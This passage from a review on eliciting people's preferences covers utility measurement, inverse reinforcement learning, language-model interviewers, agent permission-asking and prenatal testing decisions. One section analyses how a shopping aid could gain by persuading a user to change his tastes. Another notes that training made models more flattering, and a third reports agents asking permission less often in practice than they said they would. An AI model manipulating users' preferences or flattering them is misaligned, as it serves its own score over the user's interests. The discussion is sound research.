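How much harm a shift in stated utility does depends on the decision. In the simplified prostate case, a shift of 0.12 changes the advice only for men whose utility is within 0.12 of 0.64, where the options tie, and it lowers their expected utility by at most about 0.016. The volunteers were also imagining illnesses they did not have, and patients who live with bone pain may be harder to sway.

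The way people are asked about gambles for real money can change the preferences they show. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund looked for a well-known pattern in which people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. They found the pattern when participants put prices on gambles. When participants instead chose between a gamble and its expected value in cash, their decisions looked no different from random choice.

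Some distortions have a known form, and a better question can cancel them. People often treat a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is, which distorts every standard gamble. Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* avoids this by comparing two gambles with the same probabilities. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 for heads and $30 for tails. The aid lowers the tails prize to $10 and asks how large the heads prize must become to make up for it. The user says $150. The aid then repeats the question, starting from $150 for heads and $30 for tails, and the user says $220. The increases from $100 to $150 and from $150 to $220 each make up for the same loss on tails, so they are worth the same to the user. If the user gives heads too much weight, this affects both comparisons equally, and the error cancels.

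This method takes more questions than the standard gamble, and an error in the first answer carries over into the second. It also needs an outcome that the aid can vary gradually, such as money or years of life.

### Values that form or change

Lenert and colleagues concluded that utilities are "heavily influenced by, if not created during, the process of elicitation". Their results also allow a milder reading, because the gap between the groups would also persist if every volunteer had a fixed value and titration always pushed the answer upwards.

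Better evidence that people construct preferences comes from studies that measure how people's values change during a decision. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reviews several. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, people working through a decision came to place more value on the attributes of the option they eventually chose and less on those of the rejected options. Fischer and colleagues found that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option until it matches the other. In the standard gamble, naming the exact point of indifference is a matching task, while answering a bound query is a choice. An aid that switches to bound queries because they are easier may therefore also change the weights it measures.

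In Pommeranz and colleagues' own work, people found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected which outcomes looked desirable. A decision aid needs to know about trade-offs more than anything else, but in the research they review, people who were forced to make explicit trade-offs were less willing to accept the aid, although its advice was not necessarily worse.

Some preferences change predictably as an event comes closer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but who, 30 days later, would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. *Hyperbolic discounting* produces this reversal. Suppose a user divides each sum by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days he has to wait. Thirty days ahead, the $110 is worth 15.3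 to him and the $100 is worth 14.3. On the day, $110 tomorrow is worth 91.7 and $100 now is worth 100. A Markov decision process with a constant discount factor cannot represent this user. Developers of a decision aid have to decide whether it should follow his earlier preference or his later one.

### What users expect and what they experience

People often have to value things they have never tried. Hui and Boutilier, in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, studied this with a PowerPoint toolbar that predicts which text style the user wants and offers it as an icon. They defined 18 outcomes by task difficulty, the number of icons shown (1, 5 or 10), and how many of the four formatting steps the best icon saved (0, 2 or 4).

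Thirteen people answered ordinary bound queries using descriptions and screenshots. Another eight tried the options before answering each query. They formatted text ten times with one fixed toolbar and ten times with a mixture of the best and worst toolbars, in the same proportions as the gamble. This let Hui and Boutilier compare *predicted* utility (how much people expect to value something) with *experienced* utility (how much they value it in use).

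Average utilities differed significantly between people who had used the toolbar and people who had only imagined it. Those who had used it rated most outcomes higher, including those where the icons were only partly right. Those who had only imagined it apparently underestimated the value of a small saving on a recurring task. But a ten-icon toolbar that contained the right style turned out worse than people expected when the styles were hard to tell apart, perhaps because they had not foreseen having to search for it.

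The evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests. The test compared 18 averages at once with only 21 people, and just one outcome differed significantly when tested on its own. People who tried the toolbars also spent two hours on the task instead of 30 minutes, and got tired. Hui and Boutilier believe that the experienced utilities are closer to what users really prefer, but say that their design cannot prove it.

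In one shorter version, nine people had a training session with the toolbar and then answered ordinary queries. Their utilities were generally lower than those of people with no training. Hui and Boutilier suggest that a brief trial shows users the nuisance of scanning icons but not the benefit of regular help. In a second shorter version, eight other people had the same training and then answered five queries by trying the options. Their utilities moved towards those of the full two-hour group, in half the time. A free trial that is too short could therefore mislead an aid more than no trial.

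### Learning from behaviour

An aid could watch what the user does instead of asking questions. Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which their choices imply. In AI, the usual approach is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Ordinary planning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and finding the best policy. Copying the behaviour would be easier but would give no guidance in situations the user has never faced.

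Many versions assume that the user is roughly rational, in the sense that the probability that he takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the long-term value of taking a and then acting optimally. If he has two actions, worth 2 and 1, he picks the better one about 73% of the time.

Behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that software can learn to imitate an expert without learning the expert's reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that developers need further environments or extra restrictions to learn more about the reward function. Observing users in varied situations therefore helps, as long as they act sensibly in all of them.

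If he may be mistaken, there is a worse problem. Consider two men who both choose surgery for prostate cancer:

| | Utility of leakage | Believed chance of spread if he waits | Surgery, as he sees it | Waiting, as he sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful man | 0.90 | 9.4% | 0.929 | 0.895 |
| Mistaken man | 0.30 | 30% | 0.785 | 0.623 |

An aid that assumes both men know the trial's figures will infer that each gives leakage a utility of at least 0.64. That is badly wrong for the second man, who should have waited because the operation lowers his expected utility by 0.044. A third man might have surgery because he does whatever his surgeon suggests, in which case his choice is no evidence of how he values leakage.

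Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function can be made to fit every policy, because the planner can be one that produces π whatever R is, as with the man who always follows his surgeon. This holds even if the aid knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching him for longer cannot show which reward function is his.

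The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any:

- The person values nothing and just follows π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
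- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a *sensible* explanation also gives a pair of about the same length, with the opposite values. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet, which fits two opposite aims. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has a better hand.

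Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation people would accept must be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's many quirks are errors. This step is only a conjecture, since a long explanation could still be the shortest one that produces such complicated behaviour. The result about opposite values doesn't depend on it, and that result is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify a person's values.

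### Adding assumptions and other data

People do work out what others want, so they must rely on more than observation. They also use what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, give the example of a smoker who keeps trying to quit and failing. Under a model of rational choice, his behaviour may imply that he prefers to smoke. Most people would not draw that conclusion, because they also count his attempts to quit as evidence.

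Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data with only a few such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the software already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, the software studies the person's mistakes in those tasks and corrects for them in the others.

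Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who had to find their way across a map, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. Learning the biases helped somewhat, but the software had to imitate planning with a neural network, and the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption about rationality worked better. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, developers should combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

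Asking the user can supply much of what behaviour leaves out. One question about the chance of spread would reveal the mistaken man's estimate of 30%. Questions can also show whether the user was nearly indifferent or quite sure, which a single choice cannot. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) examines how hard it can be to estimate both people's attitude to risk and their consistency from the same choices. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) found that people's judgments of how strongly they prefer one lottery to another respond sensibly when the lotteries change, so an aid could use these judgments alongside choices.

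Economists have combined stated and revealed preferences for some time. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) cites evidence that careful surveys predict real choices and give similar estimates, although worries about systematic bias remain. Economists often have the two kinds of data for different people, which makes the data hard to combine. A decision aid has an advantage because it can question and observe the same user.

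### Stating or showing

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two sources directly. They recruited US adults online. Of the 296 who finished, they excluded six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, leaving 267.

Each subject first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. The subject then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf, and could look back at the 13 choices while writing. Ellis and Huang gave the choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 (the "data agent") and the written instructions to another (the "prompt agent"). The subjects then made 13 new choices, without knowing that these would serve as the benchmark. Any choice, whether made by the subject or an agent, could determine the subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to take care throughout.

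The data agent predicted 74% of the new choices and the prompt agent 71%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about 0.4 of a question in 13. An agent with no information about the subject predicted 65%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what people in general choose. The subject's past choices added nine percentage points to that baseline, and instructions added six. Two past choices helped as much as the instructions, provided those choices were not easy ones.

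The weak point was the subjects' writing. When Claude wrote instructions from a subject's 13 choices, an agent given them predicted 73% of choices correctly, about as well as the data agent. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own.

The averages hide large differences between people. The data agent did better for 46% of subjects, the prompt agent did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. So about three-quarters of subjects conveyed their preferences at least as well by choosing as by writing, though more than half did at least as well by writing.

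Choices had the largest advantage for people who depart from expected utility theory. Someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The theory rules out this reversal because the second pair simply divides each chance of winning in the first by four. Among subjects who showed no such reversals in four tests, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the prompt agent's accuracy and 2.6 in the data agent's. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects who showed reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

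Subjects also had to decide which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from guessing. While 82% picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, their expectations were poor. Those who picked the prompt agent thought on average that it was more accurate, but it was less accurate. Those who picked the data agent were right on average that it was more accurate, but they greatly overestimated its lead. Developers should therefore not let users decide how an aid learns about them. A few test choices would show which method predicts a given user better.

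Ellis and Huang's main results held when they used GPT-5.4. But when the agent had both a subject's choices and instructions, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Whoever chooses a language model therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, how much weight to give to what users say.

The benchmark somewhat favours learning from choices, because it consists of more choices of the same kind. If a subject regularly misjudges small probabilities, the data agent earns credit for repeating the error, and the prompt agent may lose credit for following a rule that the subject would defend on reflection. The new lotteries also differed slightly from the old ones, so the match rates do not measure how often subjects would have given the same answers to identical questions. The experiment is good evidence about predicting people's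 choices between lotteries, but weaker evidence about what is best for them.

### Measuring values or making them

One possible conclusion is that elicitation measures something real, but with noise. Answers and choices predict later choices, and some features of people's values are stable enough to be useful. Hui and Boutilier's users mostly preferred better suggestions and shorter toolbars, whichever way the researchers asked. If noise were the only problem, developers could deal with it by improving the measurement, with better response models, varied procedures and some observed behaviour.

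The other conclusion is that the aid partly creates the values it records. The evidence is strongest where people have little experience of the outcome and the aid requires an exact number. Both conclusions can hold for the same man, who may be certain that leakage is worse than no leakage but have no settled view on whether its utility is 0.60 or 0.72.

An aid should then treat any value in the range as possible. Over that range, surgery has a maximum regret of 0.005 and waiting 0.011, so minimax regret narrowly favours surgery. The aid should tell him that the options are nearly equal for him and that he can reasonably decide on grounds the model leaves out. If two elicitation procedures lead to clearly different recommendations with a lot at stake, the aid should explain the outcomes and give him time to think, because averaging two numbers does not give him a considered view.

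An aid that shapes preferences also needs a limit on its own influence. Armstrong and Mindermann show why, using a model in which software can change what a person wants. Suppose a shopping aid can achieve a score of 0.80 on a user's present tastes. It could also persuade him to want products that would score 1 on his new tastes but only 0.79 on his original ones. Even if the aid assigns only a 10% probability to the new tastes being his real ones, persuading him raises its expected score to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.811, so it has an incentive to do so. Developers can weaken this incentive by recording the user's values before the aid recommends anything and judging its recommendations against that record. If he later asks to change the record, somebody still has to decide whether he has learned something or the aid has persuaded him.

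## Language models as interviewers

The methods described so far use a few fixed forms of question about attributes that a developer listed beforehand. Language models remove both limits. A car buyer can tell a model that she wants a safe car, that by "safe" she means good brakes, and that her father cannot climb into anything high. The model can also suggest attributes. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list features of news articles that might matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science.

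A conversation alone doesn't provide a measure of the aid's remaining uncertainty about the user, or a rule for choosing the next question. A transcript may include a man's remark that leakage would bother him "quite a lot", but it doesn't give the probability that his utility for leakage is above 0.64, or show whether another question could change the advice. A language model will supply such a probability on request, but Handa and colleagues note that these models have struggled to quantify uncertainty and to ask informative questions. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but their estimates still need checking.

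### Asking freely, and learning to ask

The simplest design is to prompt a model to find out what the user wants and let it choose the questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced a version of this called GATE. GATE was sometimes more accurate than asking users to label examples or write their own instructions, and sometimes took them less effort. The paper leaves explicit measures of uncertainty to future work.

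Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start from complete written profiles of film viewers. A large model sorts the facts in each profile from general (favourite genres) to specific (a taste for silly humour) and writes questions that would reveal them. The facts are then deleted step by step, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. Each deletion yields a training example that pairs the remaining profile with the question that would recover the deleted facts. A smaller model learns from these examples to ask the next question based on a partial profile. In use, it starts with an empty profile and fills it in, so it asks about genre and era first and about special effects near the end.

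In the test, the model could ask a simulated viewer up to ten questions. Training raised the overlap in wording between the recovered profile and the true one from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a scale from 0 to 1. Training the simulated viewer to answer better also raised the scores, so they depend partly on the quality of the answers. A language model wrote the "true" profiles from viewers' film ratings.

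Asking general questions before specific ones makes a conversation natural, but it is not the same as choosing questions by their value. The training also rewards the model for recovering the whole profile, including facts that would never change a recommendation.

### Where questioning fails

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tests how well models uncover preferences that users do not volunteer. One model plays a user with hidden preferences, a second interviews that user, and a third judges whether the interviewer's answer satisfies all the preferences. The three tasks are playing Twenty Questions, answering a user's question, and summarizing a text to a user's taste. The interviewers were four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

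As the interviewer in Twenty Questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku identified 90% of the fruits when it knew that the object was a fruit, and 7% when it did not. An interviewer has a harder task when it must discover which attributes matter than when it only has to fill in their values.

In the second task, the interviewer could ask up to ten questions. Success varied widely by topic. The ranges below run from the worst of the four models to the best.

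| Topic of the user's question | Success with one hidden preference | Success with three |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Restaurants when travelling | 77–90% | 20–67% |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

In some interviews, the model narrowed its questions too early. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, restaurant style, and then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference. Qwen asked about cuisine, Indian regions, dishes from one region, and festivals before asking about dietary restrictions in its fifth question.

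More often, the interviewer found a preference and then failed to use it properly. The most common errors were contradicting or neglecting a known preference later in the conversation and applying it only partially in the final answer. Better questions would not fix either error. When the simulated user could comment on a draft summary of a patent instead of answering the question, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100%, but Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that many real users would make that effort.

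The high scores for medical care do not show that these models can elicit the preferences a treatment decision requires. A preference like avoiding spicy food is a simple constraint that a user can state in one sentence, but the man with prostate cancer has to weigh one harm against another. The test also ends the conversation as soon as the judge accepts an answer, while a real aid has to determine when it has enough information. The judge was also unreliable, following its instructions in only 74% of conversations according to a majority vote of three other models. Small differences in the table mean little because each topic had only ten users.

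### Giving the model a record to work from

Another approach uses the language model for conversation and a separate program to keep track of the user's preferences. OPEN, the system that Handa and colleagues built, works in six steps:

1. The language model lists ten features of the available options and ranks them by likely importance.
2. A Bayesian model gives each feature an uncertain weight. The higher a feature's rank, the more widely its weight can vary between users.
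3. The Bayesian model considers pairs of imaginary options with two features each, and selects the pair whose comparison should reveal the most about the weights.
4. The language model turns this pair into an ordinary question, with an example of each option.
5. The user chooses one, and the Bayesian model updates the weights, allowing for the chance of a mistaken answer.
6. For a new pair of real options, the language model identifies their features and the Bayesian model predicts which one the user will prefer.

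Ten features taken two at a time make 45 imaginary options and 990 pairs, few enough for the program to score them all.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people per method. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one news article from each of 15 pairs. Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian model predicted these choices better than the language model did. Its pairwise questions also led to better predictions than the language model's did. This is direct evidence that, in 2024, an explicit record improved both the questions and the use of the answers.

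The fixed question format, however, limits each answer to a choice between two options, which conveys very little. A reply such as "I read anything about science but can't stand celebrity news" gives information about two weights at once. In one of their comparisons, Handa and colleagues found that open-ended questions far outperformed pairwise ones, including those that OPEN had selected. OPEN also selects questions for how much they reveal about the weights in general, rather than for how much they would improve a decision.

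A record can also consist of constraints. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) presents MeetMate, a system that helps an organizer find a meeting time. MeetMate suggests a time, and the organizer accepts it or says what is wrong with it. A language model translates the complaint into a constraint in code, a solver finds the best time under all the constraints so far, and the cycle repeats. Buyers in procurement add constraints and rerun their software in much the same way, but with a system like MeetMate they would not need to know how to write a constraint.

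MeetMate suits preferences that people discover while reviewing suggestions. An organizer may realize that she wants a 15-minute break only after seeing a schedule with more than two hours of back-to-back meetings. Lawless and colleagues saw participants form preferences this way in a user study. MeetMate's translation of preferences into code was also accurate when compared with constraints written by human experts. But MeetMate depends on the user to notice problems. If no suggested time conflicts with a preference, the user may never mention it.

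### A few survey answers

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned record of each respondent with a rule for when to stop asking questions. It uses World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who each responded to about 130 statements on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. A statistical model trained on most of these people's answers learned which answers tend to go together. It describes each new respondent with 32 numbers and an estimate of the uncertainty in each. A second network uses this profile to slightly adjust the internal calculations of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to shift its choices towards the respondent's.

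To select a question, VISTA draws 64 profiles that fit the answers so far and predicts how a person with each profile would answer a set of target questions. It then asks the question it expects to be most informative about the target answers. This is closer to value of information than OPEN's rule is, because VISTA ignores parts of the profile that don't affect the targets. But its score reflects only the accuracy of predictions, not how bad a wrong prediction would be for the user. VISTA stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score.

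On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 possible questions and achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would bring. It had reached 70% after two questions. A standard adaptive questionnaire, which places each respondent on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions under its usual rule and reached 31%, or 42% with its best stopping threshold. VISTA did less well on a second survey, where it asked roughly a quarter of the 33 questions and reached 62.5%.

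The improvement is small. With all of a respondent's recorded answers, the steered language model correctly predicted 64.9% of that person's other answers, compared with 63.3% when it used the average profile. On statements that divide people more evenly, the figures were 55.5% and 51.9%. The statistical model alone did far better, correctly predicting 78.9% of the same answers, and 72.7% even when it used the average profile. So most of the information in the record was lost when the language model used it. For multiple-choice predictions, a developer would do better to use the statistical model directly.

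All of these answers came from records rather than live interviews. Xu and colleagues also point out that people's stated values only modestly predict their behaviour.

### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users are cheap and don't suffer from fatigue, so they are popular in this research. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely they resemble people. The study invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models' responses two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment.

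The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgments poorly, matching people's judgments far less well than people matched their own when asked again. They also raised different topics, resembled one another much more than real people do, and were more influenced by the position of an answer on the screen. Simulations may therefore help developers compare designs, but they are weak evidence about how well an aid will learn one person's values. If simulated users are too alike, an interviewer may also seem to need fewer questions than it does.

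Kirk and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much individual elicitation adds in ordinary conversation. People preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings to a generic one, but adapting it to each person's ratings added little. Ellis and Huang found a similar pattern in an experiment with lotteries. Individual values could still matter in a close decision like the prostate case. The training also made the models more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user, which people liked in a short test but may come to regret.

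Other studies from 2026 asked how people feel about being questioned. Kirk and colleagues' participants looked more favourably on systems that ask for preferences than on systems that infer them from demographics or past chats. But in *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), people who saw a direct answer alongside two possible follow-up questions most often preferred the answer. They were more open to questions when the user wanted advice or faced a dilemma, which is the usual situation for a decision aid. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) suggests that reactions to being questioned vary more between users than between tasks, although its three-day follow-up had only three participants.

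Some evidence also suggests that learning about the individual helps. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 participants preferred a personalized reply to a generic one in 62% of comparisons. They often cared about the same things, such as the level of detail, but differed on whether they wanted more or less of them.

Showing users the record of their preferences lets them correct it. In the experiments for *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants made 20 choices, each between two options. After a choice, the system stated what it had inferred, for example that the participant valued adherence to tradition, and the participant could confirm, adjust or remove the inference. Showing the inference could expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in a series of bound queries, but it could also lead people with no firm view to adopt the one the system suggests.

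### When to ask before acting

Language models increasingly act as *agents*, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or buying goods. Before each action, an agent has to decide whether to check with the user, and value of information applies to this decision too. Suppose an agent is about to delete a file, there is a 5% chance that the user wants to keep it, and asking her would reduce her utility by 0.001. If the deletion is permanent and losing a file she wanted would reduce her utility by 0.10, the expected loss from deleting it is 0.005, so the agent should ask. If the file goes to a recycle bin and recovering it would reduce her utility by 0.002, the expected loss is only 0.0001, so the agent should delete it without asking.

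*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Some scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the user can undo the action.

For 48 of the scenarios, the models also had to carry out the task with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often in these tasks than it had chosen to when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. A model's answers about when it would ask are therefore a poor guide to how often it will. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. When using tools, the models had to work out the action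 themselves, and nothing in the task mentioned permission.

Even the models' judgments changed when the same decision was presented in five equivalent formats. How often a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, the most stable model, and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, the least stable. But when a written policy determined the right decision, the three models Pochampally tested were at least 97% accurate.

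There may be no single correct rate at which a model should ask questions. The three computer science students who labelled the scenarios all agreed on only 79 of the 156. Some of the disagreement may come from careless labelling, but people also differ in how much they mind interruptions and mistakes. How often to ask is then also a preference, and the results with written policies suggest that users could state it as a rule.

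Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, propose deciding how much to delegate to an agent based on three properties of the decision. *Preference specifiability* is how fully users can state what they want before they see the options. *Outcome verifiability* is how far software can check the result against objective criteria. The third is how much is at stake and whether the user can reverse the decision. Under this proposal, an agent can reorder printer paper by itself, because the user can name the product, the agent can check the order, and a mistake costs little. For a honeymoon, it should only help with the search. They would keep medical treatment under human oversight even when preferences are fairly clear.

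This is a position paper without an experiment, and its ratings do not fully determine its advice. Choosing tonight's film and choosing a dress for a summer wedding both score low on all three properties, yet the film gets a higher level of delegation. Specifiability is also hard to judge from the type of decision alone. MeetMate's users kept discovering new preferences while scheduling meetings, a task that looks easy to specify. An agent could test specifiability for each user by asking for her rules first and then showing her a few real options. If she rejects the option her rules favour, the agent should leave the choice to her.

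## Medicine: when the right choice depends on the patient

Prenatal testing was an early test case for choosing elicitation questions by their value. It also provides the most direct comparison between the influence of patients' preferences and that of probabilities, and the comparison supports the claim that preference elicitation is a bottleneck. Other medical decisions support the claim less, because doctors often cannot predict how a treatment will turn out for a particular patient.

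### What decides a prenatal test

Around 2000, guidelines recommended offering invasive tests for chromosomal disorders only to women aged 35 or older, or at similarly raised risk. Harris, Washington and colleagues (2001), in *Decision Analysis of Prenatal Testing for Chromosomal Disorders*, used pregnant women's preference scores to evaluate this rule. When the analysis covered only miscarriage and chromosomal abnormalities, testing had the higher expected value from age 30. When it covered a comprehensive range of outcomes, testing had the higher expected value at every age. Leaving an outcome out of a model amounts to assuming that nobody cares about it, and in this case that assumption changed the advice for women under 30.

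The same analysis found that women's preferences for particular outcomes affected the best choice much more than the probability of any outcome did. This is the closest any result comes to measuring the bottleneck directly. The result depends on how widely the analysts varied each number, because a probability varied only within a narrow range is unlikely to change the advice. The finding that testing is better at every age presumably reflects the women's scores taken together, so a woman who dreads a miscarriage more than most may still do better without a test.

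In *Preferences of women facing a prenatal diagnostic choice* (1999), Kuppermann, Feeny and colleagues used standard gambles to measure the preferences of 72 women seeking genetic counselling in San Francisco. On average, the women gave first- and second-trimester pregnancy losses the same utility. Whether another birth followed mattered more, with mean utilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for losses followed by a birth and 0.84 to 0.86 for losses without one. The researchers also found substantial variation between women, and concluded that testing policies should take account of each woman's preferences. An aid that follows this advice also needs a prediction of each woman's chance of having another child.

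A doctor might guess the patient's values or use his own. Heckerling, Verp and Albert (1999), in *Patient or Physician Preferences for Decision Analysis*, examined how well this would work for the choice between amniocentesis and chorionic villus sampling (CVS), which can be done earlier in pregnancy. They had patients and their physicians rate written descriptions of the possible outcomes, built separate decision models from the two sets of ratings, and compared the models' recommendations with the test each woman chose.

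| | Result | Interval or error |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio linking the woman's choice to the model built on her preferences | 4.44 | 2.53 to 7.78 |
| Odds ratio linking the woman's choice to the model built on her physician's preferences | 1.60 | 0.79 to 3.26 |
| Agreement between the two models (kappa) | 0.085 | ± 0.063 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, so the physicians' models had no clear connection with what the women did. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A kappa of 0.085 means that advice based on the physician's values would often have differed from advice based on the patient's. These results held with different probabilities in the models and with decision rules other than expected utility.

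An important weakness of the study, which Heckerling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured preferences after the women's doctors had referred them for testing. A woman who was already leaning towards CVS may have rated the outcomes to match, as people tend to do when making a decision. The two intervals also overlap a little, so physicians' values may carry some information about their patients' choices. Finally, the study shows which model predicts a woman's choice, but that choice may not be the best one for her.

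Women with similarly raised risks do choose differently. Sadlecki, Grabiec and colleagues (2018), in *Why do patients decline amniocentesis?*, studied 177 women whose estimated risk of carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome was above 1 in 300. Of these women, 125 chose amniocentesis and 52 declined it. Differences in values may not be the only reason, because "above 1 in 300" covers both a woman at 1 in 290 and a woman at 1 in 10.

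### Does asking change what women do?

If preferences are the bottleneck, eliciting them should improve decisions. Bekker, Hewison and Thornton (2004) tested this in a randomized trial at a British hospital, reported in *Applying decision analysis to facilitate informed decision making about prenatal diagnosis*. All 117 participants had received a blood test result indicating a raised risk of Down's syndrome. Fifty-eight had a routine consultation, and 59 had one that the clinician structured using decision analysis.

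In both groups, 81% of women went on to have a diagnostic test (48 of 59 after decision analysis and 47 of 58 after routine care). Women in the decision analysis group made more informed decisions, saw their risk more realistically and over time had less *decisional conflict* (a questionnaire measure of how uncertain and uninformed people feel about a choice). Their consultations took six minutes longer, and they scored no better on knowledge.

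The trial provides no evidence that a formal treatment of values led women to different choices. Decision analysis could still have moved some women towards testing and an equal number away from it, which would leave the totals unchanged. The trial was also too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points.

A larger trial, reported in *Effect of Enhanced Information, Values Clarification, and Removal of Financial Barriers* (Kuppermann, Pena and colleagues, 2014), did find a difference in behaviour. It randomly assigned 710 pregnant women in the San Francisco Bay Area to usual care or to a computer program that took 45 to 60 minutes. The program explained the tests, gave each woman the risk for her age, asked about her values and then highlighted the strategy that best fitted her answers. The study also paid for any test her insurance did not cover.

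Although the tests were free to women in the program group, 5.9% of them had an invasive test, compared with 12.3% in usual care. More women in the program group had no test at all (25.6% vs. 20.4%), and more knew the miscarriage risk of amniocentesis (73.8% vs. 59.0%). The groups did not differ significantly in decisional conflict or regret.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the questions about values, because the women in the program group also received better information and free tests. Kuppermann and colleagues did not measure preferences before the women decided, because asking about them could have influenced the control group.

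Among the women with complete records, 75% followed the strategy that the program had highlighted. Telling every woman to start with a screening test would have matched almost as many of the program group's choices, roughly 70%, because about a quarter of the group had no test and few had an invasive one.

### How a blood test changed the question

The older studies assumed that a reliable answer required an invasive procedure with some risk of miscarriage. Laboratories can now screen for Down's syndrome by analysing fragments of fetal DNA in the mother's blood. *Women's Attitudes Toward Invasive and Noninvasive Testing When Facing a High Risk* (Seror, L'Haridon and colleagues, 2019) described this test as increasingly common compared with invasive testing. The blood test has not replaced invasive tests, which can confirm a positive result and detect abnormalities that it misses.

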